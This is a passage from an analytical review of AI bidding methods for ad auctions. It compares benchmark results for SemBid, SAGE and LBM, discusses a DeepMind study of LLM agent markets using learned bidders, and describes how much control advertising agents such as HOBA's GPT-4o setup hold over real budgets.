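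The gains on AuctionNet were larger. Zhu, Luan and colleagues divided the benchmark into three levels of conversion density and tried five budgets at each. SemBid had the highest score in 13 of the 15 cases. With many conversions and a normal budget, it scored 412, compared with 356 for the same Decision Transformer without text.

Most of this improvement came from the strategy text, since removing it cut the score to 365. A template rule sets the strategy based on the remaining budget and the quality of the available impressions, so the language model only relays the rule's recommendation. Giving a Decision Transformer the recommendation as a simple number instead would show whether putting it into words helps.

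SemBid scored 412 with its standard texts but only 340 to 368 with four alternative styles of wording, all below the 392 of the best competing method. The smallest language model also worked best, with a score of 412 at 0.5 billion parameters compared with 384 at 7 billion. An advertiser would need to test the exact wording and model on its own campaigns before relying on SemBid's lead.

### Training a small part of the model

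SAGE starts from the same 0.5-billion-parameter model as LBM-Act but leaves its weights unchanged. It adds four sets of small trainable matrices, called adapters, that modify the results of the model's calculations. A selector chooses which set to use based on a description of the advertiser's goal and limits. SAGE has 31.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 380.6 million when Cai and colleagues trained the full model.

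The fully trained model scored at most 173, compared with SAGE's 349, probably because it was poorly tuned. Cai and colleagues suggest instead that full training may damage what the model learned from text. This is doubtful, because Li and colleagues fully trained a model of the same size for LBM and reached 348.

SAGE's tables also omit LBM, even though the paper discusses it at length and reports the same results as Li and colleagues for five other language-model methods. The paper reports a 6.4% lead over the best of those five. Against LBM's published results, SAGE scores only 349 to 348 and wins fewer conversions, 371 to 382. Its lead is clearer when conversions are rare, at 35.8 to 33.4. SAGE's strongest advantage is therefore that it takes less compute to train.

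The adapters contributed little. A version with a frozen language model, no adapters and the cost limit in its instructions scored 334. Without the text about limits, it scored 236. The 16 numbers that describe each situation include the time and budget left, recent bids, prices and win rates, but not the cost limit. Some of the benefit of text may therefore come from information missing from the numerical inputs.

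### Whether rivals respond in the tests

In a replay of logged auctions, the highest rival bid for each impression is fixed, so a new bidder can win twice as many impressions as its predecessor without affecting later prices. In a live market, a rival that loses more auctions has more money left and may bid higher later that day. A rival that learns could also change its strategy for the following days.

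AuctionNet's simulator, in which 48 agents compete for the same impressions, allows the middle kind of test. Zhu, Luan and colleagues evaluated SemBid in this simulator, and Wu and colleagues replaced the existing agents with their own bidder, one after another. The other agents can react as their own budgets change, but neither study describes them as learning from the new bidder. Both Li and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues, treat AuctionNet mainly as a dataset and leave it unclear whether rivals reacted in their tests.

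The benchmark tests also don't include a sudden change in tastes like Bazaar's. They vary the budget from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal amount, which checks whether a bidder works in different conditions but not how fast it adapts when conditions change partway through a campaign.

HOBA's live test had real competitors, but the HOBA campaigns may have bid against the campaigns in the comparison group. Some of HOBA's gain could therefore have been taken from those campaigns, and that part would disappear once every campaign used HOBA. Wu and colleagues report that the return on spending was still 3.5% higher after they extended HOBA to all ads on December 15. But no comparison group was running by then, and the weeks before and after Christmas are hard to compare with any others. Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason for caution, because it rules out any efficient method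 that keeps every budget-limited bidder's regret low in all markets.

### Small networks that bid for language models

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026), language model agents buy and sell unfinished tasks. The winner of each auction works on the task and sells the result to the next agent, and whoever completes the task correctly receives a reward. The language models stay frozen and only work on the tasks. Each agent also has a small neural network that learns how much to bid, and all the bidders learn at the same time.

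Suppose an agent expects to spend 10 cents on its own work on a task and then resell the task for 60 cents, so the task is worth 50 cents to it. In a first-price auction, the agent shades its bid by multiplying this value by a factor such as 0.9. It then bids 45 cents and expects to earn 5 cents if it wins. The network has to learn both the value and the factor, and the resale price depends on what other agents are learning.

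The most successful learning rule, Mirror Descent, lowers the factor a little after every win and raises it by a similar proportion after every loss. Against a rival whose bids vary randomly, such a rule settles near the bid that wins half the time. In the earlier example of a bidder with a value of 80, the rule would settle near 25 when the rival bids between 0 and 50. The expected profit would be 27.5, compared with 32 for the best bid. When the rival moves to between 30 and 80, the rule would settle near 55, which happens to be the best bid. The rule adapts without storing old averages, but it doesn't directly maximise profit.

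Gemp and colleagues tested the market on research questions whose answers were spread across four collections of documents. They compared it with single agents that could search the collections for up to eight steps. The market's agents all used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| System | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
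| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |
| Market, Mirror Descent | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |

The market made a cheap model almost as accurate as an expensive one, but only with a suitable bidding rule. PPO, a standard RL method, compares each profit with the agent's recent average. An agent that raises its bid and still loses earns nothing, which is below its average, so PPO trains it to bid less when it should have bid even higher. As competition grew, agents trained with PPO increasingly underbid.

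The advantage was smaller in other tasks. On mathematics problems, an auction using PPO reached 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a prompted coordinator. On questions that required combining two paragraphs, the market was no more accurate than a single Flash-Lite agent and cost about eight times as much, including the cost of the model that assessed each agent's relevance.

The first-price market worked only when agents competed. In a translation task with one agent per step, the buyer had no reason to bid much above zero, so agents earlier in the chain could not cover their costs and dropped out, and the market collapsed. Mirror Descent and PPO kept the market working with two agents per step, while Thompson sampling needed four.

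Language still influences the bids in the research market through a separate language model, which rates each agent's relevance to the current task from 0 to 10. The bidding networks receive only these ratings. The rating model accounts for almost half of the market's cost. Gemp and colleagues chose trained networks because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly. They did not enter prompted LLM bidders in the same market, so their results don't show how much worse such bidders would have done.

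### What advertising agents control in practice

HOBA gives the clearest account of a language model's authority over real advertising money. By the second half of December 2025, GPT-4o was choosing hourly settings for every ad on the platform. It could raise the maximum bid or speed up spending by as much as half without a person approving each change. It could not place a bid or exceed the ranges engineers had written into the code.

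Some of the tools that platforms offer advertisers manage whole campaigns. According to PPC Land's *Advertising platforms merge behind AI agents as infrastructure scramble intensifies*, Amazon introduced an agent that can set up and adjust campaigns across search, display and streaming television from a single prompt. The agent recommends budgets, which suggests that the advertiser still decides how much to spend. It is less clear whether the agent can move money between parts of a campaign without approval, and this may matter just as much to the advertiser.

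The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commission, describes a similar division of labour in *AdTech 3.0*, published on November 13, 2026. Organisations are using or exploring agents to set campaign goals, choose audiences and coordinate advertising across systems, but these agents still depend on existing advertising technology. The regulator's main legal point is that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information even if an agent runs the campaign. The report deals with privacy and data protection, so this rule doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent wastes a budget.

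Some people in the industry doubt that current products are really "agents". Jamie Allen, who directs Nvidia's AI work for advertising technology, argued in Digiday's *Agentic advertising is closer than you think and further than you hope* that autonomous financial decisions need very specific safeguards, which most "agentic" advertising lacks. Allen also distinguished real autonomy from an automated workflow that people control through a chat window.

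Faster infrastructure may eventually let agents act closer to the individual auction. The advertising industry is developing a standard, the Agentic RTB (real-time bidding) Framework, that is meant to cut delays by up to 80%, but IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* describes it as too early for wide use. Even if the 2.5 seconds that LBM's adviser takes to answer were cut by 80%, each answer would still take half a second, five times as long as HOBA's platform allows for a bid.
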